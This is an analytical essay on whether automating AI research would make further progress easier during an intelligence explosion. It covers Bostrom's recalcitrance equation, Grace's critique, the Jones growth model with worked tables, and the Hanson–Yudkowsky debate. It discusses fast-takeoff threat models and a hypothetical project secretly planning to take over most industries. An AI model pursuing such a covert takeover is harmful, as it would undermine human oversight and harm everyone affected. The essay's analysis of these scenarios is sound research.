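# Whether AI That Does AI Research Would Make Further Progress Easier at the Start of an Intelligence Explosion

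## The intelligence explosion and the idea of recalcitrance

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast, accelerating growth in the ability of artificial intelligence, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Much of the argument about whether one could happen is about whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder. Each improvement yields a better AI researcher, but it also uses up an idea that can't be discovered again. If the next step becomes easier, or only slightly harder, progress could far outpace the people who started it. If it becomes much harder, better AI researchers may only maintain the old pace.

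### Good's argument and the step it assumes

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

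The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). In his reconstruction, a machine more intelligent than humans is also better than humans at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed the first such machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same holds for its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

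However, machines can keep improving forever and still improve only a little in total. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than its parent, as Good's argument requires, but the combined gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Good also doesn't specify how long each new design takes. To get an explosion, he had to assume that a better designer always yields faster improvement, which means that the designer's extra skill always outweighs the extra difficulty of the next job, but he gives no reason to believe this in his famous passage.

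In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) identify the same gap. They quote Good's sentence and argue that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the self-improvement loop.

Chalmers separates Good's argument from a second one about speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and human-level AI takes over the design of processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. In this "speed explosion", machines only have to become faster, not cleverer. Like Good's argument, it relies on an assumption about difficulty, in this case that difficulty stays constant, so that every doubling takes two years of the designers'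 own working time.

Writers also differ over what counts as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while many others use it for any very fast and accelerating growth. The related phrase "recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. In a note on their paper, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for fully autonomous improvement. METR advises asking how strong the feedback is. That seems right, since some feedback plainly exists and the dispute is over its strength.

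### Bostrom's milestones and takeoff speeds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the difficulty of making a system more intelligent "recalcitrance" and includes it in an equation. He asks how long it would take to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to radical superintelligence, setting aside how long it will take to build the first such machine. The two questions are separate, so someone can expect a very long wait for human-level machine intelligence and a very short one from there to superintelligence.

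Bostrom plots the capability of the most advanced system against time and marks four points on the curve:

- The human baseline is the intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. Bostrom fixes it at the level of 2014, so that the mark does not move if people improve. The takeoff begins when a machine reaches it.
- Crossover is the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and work done on it by others drives less.
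- The civilization baseline is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, again fixed at the level of 2014.
- Strong superintelligence is a level vastly greater than that combined capability. The takeoff ends there.

Crossover matters most for the argument and is the hardest of the four to picture. Bostrom concedes in a note that it may be a period rather than a sharp point, during which the system outperforms the outside research team on more and more tasks. In *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace (2014) offers another definition, that a project reaches crossover when its inputs are mostly its own outputs. She uses Google as an example. If the company makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their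 time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is almost nothing, which shows that a tool can help its makers every day and still be very far from crossover.

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, which leaves time to train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, which is long enough to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, so the outcome depends on preparations people have already made.

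Bostrom admits that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent "outside myth and religion". The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, but his case has to rest entirely on theory because the historical evidence is against it.

### Effort divided by difficulty

The theory starts from one line:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

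Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of making the system smarter, or how much effort a given gain in intelligence takes. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone says how to quantify its terms. Without that, it is close to a definition, and nobody can refute it. But it splits one vague question into a question about effort and another about difficulty. It also suggests a way to measure difficulty, since recalcitrance can be worked out from how much effort went into a system and how fast the system improved.

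Recalcitrance can both rise and fall over time. People usually make the easiest improvements first, which leaves the harder ones, but some improvements make later ones easier. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go in quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy because few places remain. He thinks the difficulty of genetically enhancing human intelligence would also change direction. It is very hard while selective breeding is the only method, would get easier with cheap genetic testing and embryo selection, and would get harder again once people had used the best existing gene variants.

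Optimization power comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world to the extent that its work reaches the project. Before crossover, most of it comes from the project and the world. Bostrom expects optimization power to grow even then, because a system that reaches the human level will attract money, researchers and computing power. After crossover, the system supplies more than the other two sources together, and every gain in its ability increases the optimization power available for the next gain.

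He works through two cases to show what this feedback can do. Write I for intelligence. In the first case recalcitrance is a constant k, all the effort comes from the system, and the effort equals I. Then

dI/dt = I / k

and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling again and again in equal times. Bostrom thinks that the doubling time could be as short as seconds in some scenarios. Constant difficulty is enough for this, but rising difficulty can undo it. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, the two would cancel and intelligence would climb in a straight line, feedback or no feedback.

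The second case is more dramatic. Before crossover, a constant outside effort c doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in the pattern 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. Now let the system's own effort join in, with the same fall in recalcitrance:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At crossover the system contributes as much as everyone else, so I equals c and the total effort has doubled. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capacity reaches a thousand times its crossover level just before month 18, and at month 18 the formula gives an infinite capacity. Physical limits on computing would stop the growth before then.

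Bostrom offers both cases as illustrations, and the second depends heavily on its starting point, an 18-month doubling. This resembles Moore's law, the long-run tendency of computing power per dollar to double about every 18 months. But Bostrom acknowledges in a note that the chip industry did not achieve that with constant effort. Spending on factories and the number of engineers both rose, so Moore's law alone is not evidence of such rapid growth per unit of effort. He suggests that progress in software may make up the difference. If it does not, then recalcitrance was falling more slowly than 1/I, or even rising, and the second case does not describe the past.

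### What goes into AI progress

In Bostrom's account, people can improve a human-level machine through its algorithms, its "content" (what it knows) and its hardware. Algorithms and content are software, and hardware today means chips.

Software progress lets the same chips do more. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. On their figures, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. More chips also raise ability, because developers can train larger models for longer. A better algorithm can spread across existing machines as fast as they can copy it, whereas new chips need factories, which Bostrom estimates take several years to build in normal conditions.

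AI developers use computing power in three ways. Training produces a finished model. Experiments test research ideas, mostly at smaller scale, before anyone commits to a large training run. Inference runs finished models for customers or for the developer's own staff.

Training runs for released models are a small part of developers' spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate that these runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and unreleased models took most of the rest. These estimates are shares of spending and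 have wide error bars. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the calculations performed, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Inference is also a large expense. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for research and development computing, based on press reports of a projection made that December.

Besides computing power, progress requires training data and research labour. AI researchers would supply the labour that people supply now, but they would need inference compute to run and experiment compute to test their ideas. Optimization power in the modern setting therefore depends on both labour and chips, and adding a great deal of one may not make up for a lack of the other.

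### The whole chain

Bostrom's conclusion needs more than his equation. Grace sets out the argument in ten steps, here in shortened form, with the two claims about difficulty in italics:

1. By definition, growth in intelligence is optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. *Recalcitrance will probably drop or hold steady when AI reaches the human level.*
3. Optimization power will increase after AI reaches the human level.
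4. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay high for a while before crossover.
5. A high ratio before crossover means either explosive growth or a crossover close at hand.
6. So human-level AI will reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster as the AI's capacity grows.
8. *Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.*
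9. So AI at crossover will reach superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace does not think the argument holds. She considers step 5 the most controversial, and she is not satisfied with the case for a surge of effort either. She observes that projects often attract new money and attention without growing to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. She also looked at renewable energy, where public research funding in rich countries jumped around 1980. The measures of technical progress she found showed surprisingly little relation to that funding. She presents this as a single example, but it is a reason not to infer progress from budgets alone.

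The dispute over whether progress gets easier concerns steps 2 and 8, and Bostrom's wording is more careful than the summary on both. For step 2, he writes that recalcitrance "at the critical juncture seems low", which is a claim about its level, while Grace's version is about its direction. Recalcitrance could fall at the human level and still be high. Bostrom says only that a fall is "quite possible", partly because a new system might quickly absorb what humanity has already written. By the end of the chapter he grants that the recalcitrance curve in this region is "not yet well characterized" and that nobody can exclude a slow takeoff.

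Grace gives no page reference for step 8, but the book contains a version of it. In the passage with the two worked cases, Bostrom writes that recalcitrance might stay low around crossover and for "some distance beyond", perhaps until physical limits are near. He doesn't argue for this separately, although the last and longest part of the climb depends on it.

Because Bostrom expects effort to grow, he holds that a fast or moderate takeoff would be a real possibility even if recalcitrance were constant or slightly increasing around the human level. Critics who argue that AI research is getting harder therefore also have to show that it is getting harder quickly enough to cancel the growth in effort, including the effort that AI systems supply.

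## What it means for progress to become easier

Suppose a laboratory makes one important improvement to its AI systems every month, then starts using AI as researchers and makes ten a month. Its staff would reasonably say that progress has become easier. Under Bostrom's equation, either each improvement takes a tenth of the effort it did before, or each takes the same effort and the laboratory has ten times as much effort available. In the second case, the pace will drop again if ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of AI labour grows.

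### Three meanings of "easier"

"Easier" can mean any of the following:

- Each unit of effort achieves more, so a researcher whose ability has not changed would get through the next step with less work. This is lower recalcitrance.
- More effort goes in, because AI systems supply it. This is higher optimization power.
- Each human hour or each dollar achieves more. Lower recalcitrance and higher optimization power can both produce this.

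Productivity figures usually measure output per hour of human labour or per dollar. If a company's engineers finish twice as many projects after adopting AI, a figure for output per engineer leaves out the AI's work. A laboratory of 100 researchers might add AI systems able to do as much research as another 900 people. If ten times the effort brings ten times the progress, progress per human researcher rises tenfold, but recalcitrance does not change.

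Bostrom counts AI research as optimization power, which he calculates by adding three terms, one of them the system's own contribution. He explains in a note that the relevant ability is the system's skill at design work that improves itself. He treats rewriting itself and designing a successor the same way. However good the AI researcher is, its work belongs in the numerator of the fraction. Automation alone therefore does not lower recalcitrance, and anyone who argues that AI research will get easier because AI will do it has so far described only a growing supply of effort.

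A growing supply of research effort may be enough for a fast takeoff, and Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 6* treats falling recalcitrance, meaning that further progress gets easier, as an additional reason to expect one. Either reason could hold without the other. Evidence that AI systems are good at research does not show that the remaining problems are getting easier, and research effort could still surge even if ideas are getting harder to find.

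### Copies, insight and discovery

A company could run a million copies of an AI system exactly as good as an average researcher. This would hugely increase optimization power but leave recalcitrance unchanged, because each copy would find the next idea as hard to reach as an average human researcher does. The company would not get a million times the progress, since many copies would try the same things.

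People disagree about how much easier progress would become. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle" in which engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy scientific discoveries have already been made. Millions of von Neumanns then accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If output grew with the logarithm of the number of copies, going from a thousand copies to a million would only double it, whereas square-root growth would multiply it by about 32. Yudkowsky presents the fizzle as one of several positions in the debate and defends a much faster scenario himself.

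Like the work of the million copies, a single researcher's exceptional insight counts as effort, because optimization power is weighted by quality. If that researcher left, everyone else would find the remaining problems as hard as before. Colleagues may well feel that the field has become easy while the researcher is there, since problems that defeated them for years are solved in weeks. The definition has a weakness here, because Bostrom gives no method for weighting quality. If researchers' quality were measured only by how much progress they made, every burst of progress would count as better effort and recalcitrance could never change.

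A discovery that opens a new line of work lowers recalcitrance. For example, if someone found a reliable way to tell from an experiment on a small model whether an idea would work in a large one, every researcher, human or AI, could test more ideas with the same time and chips, even after the discoverer had left. Bostrom calls a run of such improvements an "improvement cascade".

An AI might well make such a discovery. Its work would count as effort, and the lasting result would count as a fall in difficulty, but a human who made the same discovery would have produced the same fall. AI researchers would also use up easy ideas sooner than people would. Automation moves a field along its recalcitrance curve faster, whether progress is getting easier or harder.

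### Effort and difficulty in Bostrom's worked cases

Bostrom's second worked case uses the formula dI/dt = (c + I) × I, where c is outside effort and I is intelligence. After crossover, effort grows because the system grows, and each unit of effort also raises intelligence by more. Holding one or both of these factors at their crossover level shows how much each contributes. The times in this table follow from Bostrom's formula, with the same 18-month doubling before the system contributes.

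| After crossover | Next doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and recalcitrance both stay constant | 13 months | about 1,080 years |
| Only effort grows | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Only recalcitrance falls | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Effort grows and recalcitrance falls | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |

Neither the fall in recalcitrance nor the growth in effort comes close to producing Bostrom's result on its own. The fall in recalcitrance contributes somewhat more, but it depends on Bostrom's assumption that constant effort would double capacity every 18 months. He considers this assumption more plausible for chips and software together than for chips alone.

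The first doubling takes between 7.5 and 13 months in every row, so someone who watched only the months around crossover would struggle to tell whether a thousandfold gain would take under a year and a half or a thousand years. Bostrom claims only that the feedback around crossover strongly tends to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise be.

### The Jones growth model

Bostrom picked his two patterns of recalcitrance as illustrations. Economists have a model in which the pattern is a number that data can help to fix. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and Cunningham and colleagues are among those who now apply it to AI:

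dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is research effort, and dA/dt is how much efficiency improves per unit of time. The two exponents describe two ways research can produce less progress than expected.

Lambda (λ) measures how much researchers get in each other's way. If it is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If it is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the effort, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.

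Beta (β) represents the depletion of ideas, or "fishing out". Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, unless effort rises enough to compensate. With a constant number of researchers, technology would therefore grow more slowly than exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, explains that Jones thought growth had not slowed in this way because better technology had also supported an exponentially growing population, so more people were finding ideas even as ideas got harder to find.

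We can translate the model into Bostrom's terms by treating A as his measure of intelligence and L^λ as optimization power, which already excludes duplicated work. Recalcitrance is then A^(β−1). Bostrom's patterns correspond to particular values of β, as the next table shows. The last column assumes that λ is 1 and that the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its own efficiency.

| β | Effort for a fixed step, each time A doubles | Effort for the next doubling, each time A doubles | Growth when AI does the research |
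|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (recalcitrance falls as 1/I) | halves | stays the same | infinite in finite time |
| 0.5 | falls 29% | rises 41% | infinite in finite time |
| 1 (constant recalcitrance) | stays the same | doubles | exponential |
| 2 (recalcitrance rises with I) | doubles | quadruples | straight line |

The row for β = 0.5 shows how two people can disagree about difficulty and both be right. Suppose software efficiency, A, has risen a hundredfold. The same absolute gain in A now takes a tenth of the effort it used to, but a doubling takes ten times as much. For any β between 0 and 1, fixed gains get easier while doublings get harder, because a doubling is a larger absolute gain as A grows. The size of both effects depends on β.

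Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each equal-sized step, while economists who say that ideas are getting harder to find generally mean the effort per doubling, or per percentage point of growth. If each doubling of software efficiency took 41 percent more effort than the last, research would be getting harder by the economists' measure, but recalcitrance would be falling, because each doubling covers twice as many steps as the one before. Constant recalcitrance is therefore a pessimistic assumption by the economists' standard, since it means that each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last. Effort per doubling is the more useful measure for the question of acceleration, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips.

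Bostrom's equation does not translate exactly into the Jones model. Bostrom starts from the general idea that intelligence rises faster with more effort or a more responsive system, then writes the speed as effort divided by recalcitrance. Doubling the effort therefore doubles the speed at any given recalcitrance, which is true in the Jones model only if λ is 1. If λ were 0.5 and every researcher counted in full as effort, hiring a million times as many researchers would raise measured recalcitrance a thousandfold, even though ideas had become no harder to find.

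### When growth accelerates

So far L could be anything. If AI systems do the research, then L depends on A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the usual assumption, which is that AI labour equals the computing power available for research multiplied by the efficiency with which AI systems use it. With C for computing power,

L = C × A

Substituting this into the Jones model gives

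dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Now keep the number of chips fixed, so that C^λ is a constant, and divide by A to get the growth rate:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is bigger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. Growth therefore accelerates only if the ratio

r = λ / β

is greater than 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

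The ratio also has a plain meaning. Go back to a world in which effort grows at a steady rate from outside. The growth rate of A is L^λ / A^β, and it can hold steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. This happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L, so every doubling of research effort supports r doublings of software efficiency. In the automated case each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and that larger workforce can support r further doublings. If r is 1.2, every doubling more than pays for the next. If it is 0.8, each one falls a little short. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is greater than 1 in exactly the same cases.)

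Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding up feedback loops. Efficiency affects its own growth directly, with an elasticity of 1−β, and indirectly through the AI systems that do research. In the simple case the indirect effect adds λ, and growth accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. Their version also allows the indirect effect to be weaker. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency raised useful research labour by only half a percent, the indirect effect would add λ/2, and λ would have to be more than twice β for growth to accelerate. The threshold of r = 1 therefore depends on the assumption that a gain in efficiency raises useful research labour by the same percentage.

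When r is below 1 in the Jones model, efficiency still rises without limit, but more slowly than an exponential. Progress can still be very fast if the starting pace is high. This differs from Yudkowsky's fizzle, in which an AI that reinvests its gains soon approaches a ceiling.

### A tenfold speed-up with and without acceleration

Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months until AI takes over the research. The extra labour immediately makes progress ten times as fast, so the first doubling takes 0.6 months. After that, the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, and the total time is the sum of ten doublings.

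| | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| Tenfold jump, λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | 0.6 months | 0.3 months | about 4.5 months |
| Tenfold jump, λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) | 0.6 months | 1.1 months | about 8.4 months |
| Tenfold jump, then constant effort, β = 0.5 | 0.6 months | 13.6 months | about 45 months |

Ten doublings make software roughly a thousand times as efficient. If r is 1.2, progress keeps speeding up and the ten doublings take less than five months. If r is 0.8, progress slows from the start, with each doubling taking about 7 percent longer than the last. Even so, ten doublings take less than nine months, compared with five years at the old pace. The laboratory would return to its old pace of one doubling every six months only after about 33 doublings, which would take more than six years. Software would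 then be ten billion times as efficient, but some limit on what algorithms can achieve would very probably have stopped progress before that.

The last row shows that the jump would not speed up progress for long without the feedback. If effort rose once and then stayed constant, the seventh doubling would be nearly as slow as those before the jump, and later ones would be slower. AI labour that grows with the software makes a large difference even when it cannot fully keep up.

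A jump in effort can therefore bring very fast progress even if rising difficulty eventually slows it. Showing that r is below 1 would rule out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a year in which AI changes more than it did in the previous five. Similarly, a burst of rapid progress after automation would not prove that r is above 1, because the two automated cases in the table take almost the same time to complete their first few doublings.

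The example assumes a tenfold jump in speed, which is demanding when λ is below 1. It would take about 46 times as much effort if λ is 0.6, and about 316 times as much if λ is 0.4. The "old pace" is generous in the other direction, because six-month doublings could continue only if human effort and computing power kept growing. Realistic values for r have to be determined empirically, and the model assumes that a fixed stock of chips would not slow the AI researchers' experiments.

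For r = 1.2, the formula also gives infinite efficiency after about nine months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the continuous equation is misleading because improvement comes in rounds. An AI system has to design, train or modify something before the next round can use it. The paper calls the length of a round the "generation time" and proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if it shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a week, for example, growth may still be faster than any exponential, but efficiency remains finite on every date.

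Yudkowsky's comparison with the first nuclear reactor shows how much the length of a round can affect the speed of growth. In the Chicago pile of 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The pile took two minutes to double its output, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled its output every tenth of a second.

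### Whether difficulty has a unit

This arithmetic needs numbers for progress and effort. An obvious objection to Bostrom is that intelligence has no agreed unit, so recalcitrance has none either. Bostrom would calculate recalcitrance by dividing effort by the rate of improvement. If progress slows while effort stays constant, recalcitrance must have risen, and nothing else in his account could confirm or contradict that.

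*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* divides the problem into two parts. The first is that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Many measure it by performance on a wide range of tasks, while the AI researcher François Chollet argues that it is how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so a system's training data and computing power count against it. Even people who measure intelligence by task performance would have to decide how much weight to give each task.

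The second part would remain even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, because a ranking does not show how far apart the systems are. The paper illustrates this with chess. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player with twice another's strength has two-to-one odds of winning. Suppose a programming team of constant size adds 100 Elo points to its chess program every year. If progress is measured in Elo points, the gain is the same each year and recalcitrance is constant. But the same 100 points multiply the program's strength by about 1.8, so if progress is measured in strength, each year's gain is larger than the last and recalcitrance is falling.

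Claims that recalcitrance rises or falls near the human level therefore have no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. This seems to me the most damaging objection to Bostrom's equation as he states it.

The choice of scale for intelligence matters less for claims about time. Bostrom's fast, moderate and slow takeoffs are lengths of time between two levels of ability, and those lengths are the same whatever scale is used. We can also measure the gap between two named systems by how many years of work researchers of a fixed standard would need to get from one to the other, which requires a unit of effort but no unit of intelligence.

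The growth model largely avoids the problem by measuring software efficiency instead of intelligence. Efficiency has a natural unit, since software is twice as efficient if it reaches the same ability with half the computing power. But as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, this makes it a model of an efficiency explosion, in which the same chips provide ever more AI labour of a given quality. It does not directly describe AI becoming smarter. The paper treats the model as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was a better use of their time.

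Efficiency can also mislead by accelerating when ability does not, which Cunningham and colleagues note could happen, for example, if ability had a hard ceiling. The measured growth in efficiency also depends on the test. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is for predicting text, and they say a fuller account would include practical abilities and how gains vary with model size.

Effort also needs a unit, and economists usually count researchers, spending or chips instead of weighting effort by quality. This makes it possible to estimate r from past data. However, if effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, not each number separately. We can tell from the ratio whether growth would accelerate, but how quickly depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1, r is still 1.2, but the ten doublings in the example take about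 5.6 months instead of 4.5.

Research effort is harder to measure when AI systems do some of the research. Counting their contribution requires estimating how many human researchers each system is equivalent to, and that number will vary from task to task. Inferring it from how much faster research goes assumes that the problems stayed equally hard. The distinction between effort and difficulty is therefore least certain around crossover, where Bostrom's argument most depends on it.

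## Reasons to expect a drop in difficulty near the human level

Bostrom's equation does not imply that difficulty falls when a machine reaches the human level. That level is just where evolution happened to arrive, and engineers might find the work no easier or harder once they pass it. An argument for a drop there has to connect the human level to the way people build AI.

Bostrom's clearest case is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain and run a copy as software. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises him, recalcitrance would probably fall after the first human emulation, because the work would change from scanning tissue and interpreting images, which takes a lot of expensive equipment, to editing software. This change would come at the human level because the first human emulation is a copy of a human. AI that people design or train has no such turning point,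 and Bostrom finds the difficulty of improving its algorithms hard to judge. He still gives three reasons why that difficulty might be lower than it looks, along with one reason involving existing text and one involving chips.

### A last missing insight

A team might have every part of a capable AI except one. It has the chips, the training data and good methods for memory and planning, but its system can't tell when its own reasoning has gone wrong. Years of work on the other parts would then produce little visible progress. Once someone found the missing method, the system could make full use of the other parts, and its ability would jump with almost no further effort. Bostrom thinks that an AI held back in this way could go from below the human level to far above it without stopping in between.

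Grace accepts that this is conceivable but thinks it rarely happens on a large scale. She also sees nothing in it specific to intelligence, since one could make the same argument about any unfinished project, including the biological methods of improving human intelligence that Bostrom discusses in the same chapter.

The economist Robin Hanson had already argued against the idea that a few insights could matter so much. He debated the speed of AI self-improvement with Yudkowsky online in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which picks a set of tools that improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. He asked why anyone should believe such a plan would work, whether the tools are ordinary software or AI minds.

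Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart had the right insights very early. In 1968 his team showed computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Yet the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because an effective tool also needs "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of people who build and use it.

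Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Engelbart lacked a strong enough feedback loop. He thought the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Better text editing might save a programmer an hour a week, but it does not make anyone much better at inventing text editors.

One team running out of money is weak evidence for a general law. But if Hanson is right about how tools improve, a system that lacked one great insight would usually also lack thousands of small ones, and finding the great one would not make everything else work at once. His claim is a much weaker objection to the idea that AI could speed up research. Finding thousands of small insights is a matter of effort, and a laboratory running thousands of AI researchers would have its own large community of tool builders.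 It would still have to wait for the insights that come from customers using the product.

AI may also differ from Engelbart's tools in a way that makes a late insight more powerful. Richard Ngo raises this possibility in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post about how suddenly AI might improve, when he asks whether insight and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, growth in computing power makes up for a missing idea, and progress stays smooth. If they are complements, an idea has a larger effect when there are more chips to apply it to, so an idea found ten years late produces a bigger jump than it would have on time. A business comparison from Yudkowsky fits the second case. An innovation that costs $1 million and makes every process 1 percent better is a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million and a great one for a company worth $1 billion.

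Ngo is very uncertain but guesses that AI has moved from the first condition to the second. He adds that whole fields can overlook good ideas for a long time, as AI researchers did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He expects his opponents to respond with evidence from the research group AI Impacts that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies.

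There may therefore be one last missing insight, and its effect could be large because so much computing power is now in use. But nobody has given a reason to expect it when AI is near the human level rather than well before or after.

### Progress that observers miss

Bostrom's second reason is that a system's performance can depend on only one of its two parts, which hides progress in the other. Suppose one part uses specialised techniques, the other does general reasoning, and the system always uses the better answer. The specialised part scores 50 on some test and gains 1 point a year. The general part scores 10 and gains 10 points a year. For more than four years the system's score rises by 1 point a year, because the general part's answers are worse. Once the general part overtakes the specialised one, the score rises by 10 points a year. The team's effort has not changed, so the system's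 measured recalcitrance has dropped to a tenth of what it was.

His third reason is that people see all systems below the human level as equally stupid. If an AI improved steadily from the level of a mouse to the level of a chimpanzee, most people would notice very little. If it then continued at the same rate and went from the level of the least able human to that of the most able in a few months, they would think they were seeing an explosion. People who had judged the difficulty of AI by the earlier period would have overestimated it.

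Grace objects that both of these are ways to mistake low recalcitrance for high recalcitrance, and that they do not explain what would make recalcitrance low. In the example with numbers, general reasoning was improving by 10 points a year from the beginning, and anyone who had tested it separately would have known. The steadily improving AI never gets easier to improve.

Her objection is completely right about the third reason but a little too strong for the second. When the general part takes over, the whole system's abilities do improve faster, even though work on that part is as hard as before. But this happens wherever the two lines cross, which need not be near human ability. The misjudgement is also less likely now that researchers give each new model the same tests as the last, because those tests show a steady climb long before it reaches the human range.

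Another commenter on *Superintelligence 6* suggests a different bias may be at work. A problem that researchers have broken into ten known sub-problems can look harder than one nobody has examined, even though breaking it down is progress. The work needed to reach the human level could then look harder than the work beyond it simply because people have studied it more closely.

Bostrom's two-part system would switch at the human level in one case, where the system is a whole laboratory and its two parts are the human researchers and the AI. While the AI does a research task worse than the staff, the laboratory gives the task to people, and improving the AI does not speed it up. Once the AI does the task better, the pace depends on how fast the AI improves. This switch happens at the human level by definition, but it increases effort rather than reducing difficulty.

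### Text that a new system could read at once

An overhang is an existing resource that a new system could exploit immediately. Bostrom's first example is everything people have written. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23,000 years to read a trillion words. A machine that understood text as well as a person does, and read it millions of times as fast, could soon know far more than anyone alive, so its abilities would rise steeply for very little research effort.

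Grace doubts that a machine like this could exist without having already read most of the internet. Developers would surely have used the text to get a less intelligent system up to the human level. In general, she thinks that any resource a system can exploit without human-level intelligence will be used up before AI reaches that level.

A commenter tests her objection by imagining that machines below some threshold can't read at all, so the text stays untouched until they cross it. But the commenter admits that this only moves the problem, because the sudden arrival of the ability to read would then need an explanation, and the unread text could not provide it.

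Developers went on to build AI in the way Grace expected. Years before any model could carry out research on its own, they trained language models to predict the next word across a large part of the text that people have published online. Models did not need to be at the human level to learn from this text, and it was the main thing that brought them closer to that level.

Some of the overhang may be left, because a better AI could learn more from the same texts. For example, it could connect results from two fields whose researchers never read each other's papers, or notice that an old experiment answers a new question. Companies also hold a great deal of code and internal writing that outsiders can't use. Nobody knows how much what's left would help, and developers have already drawn heavily on the overhang.

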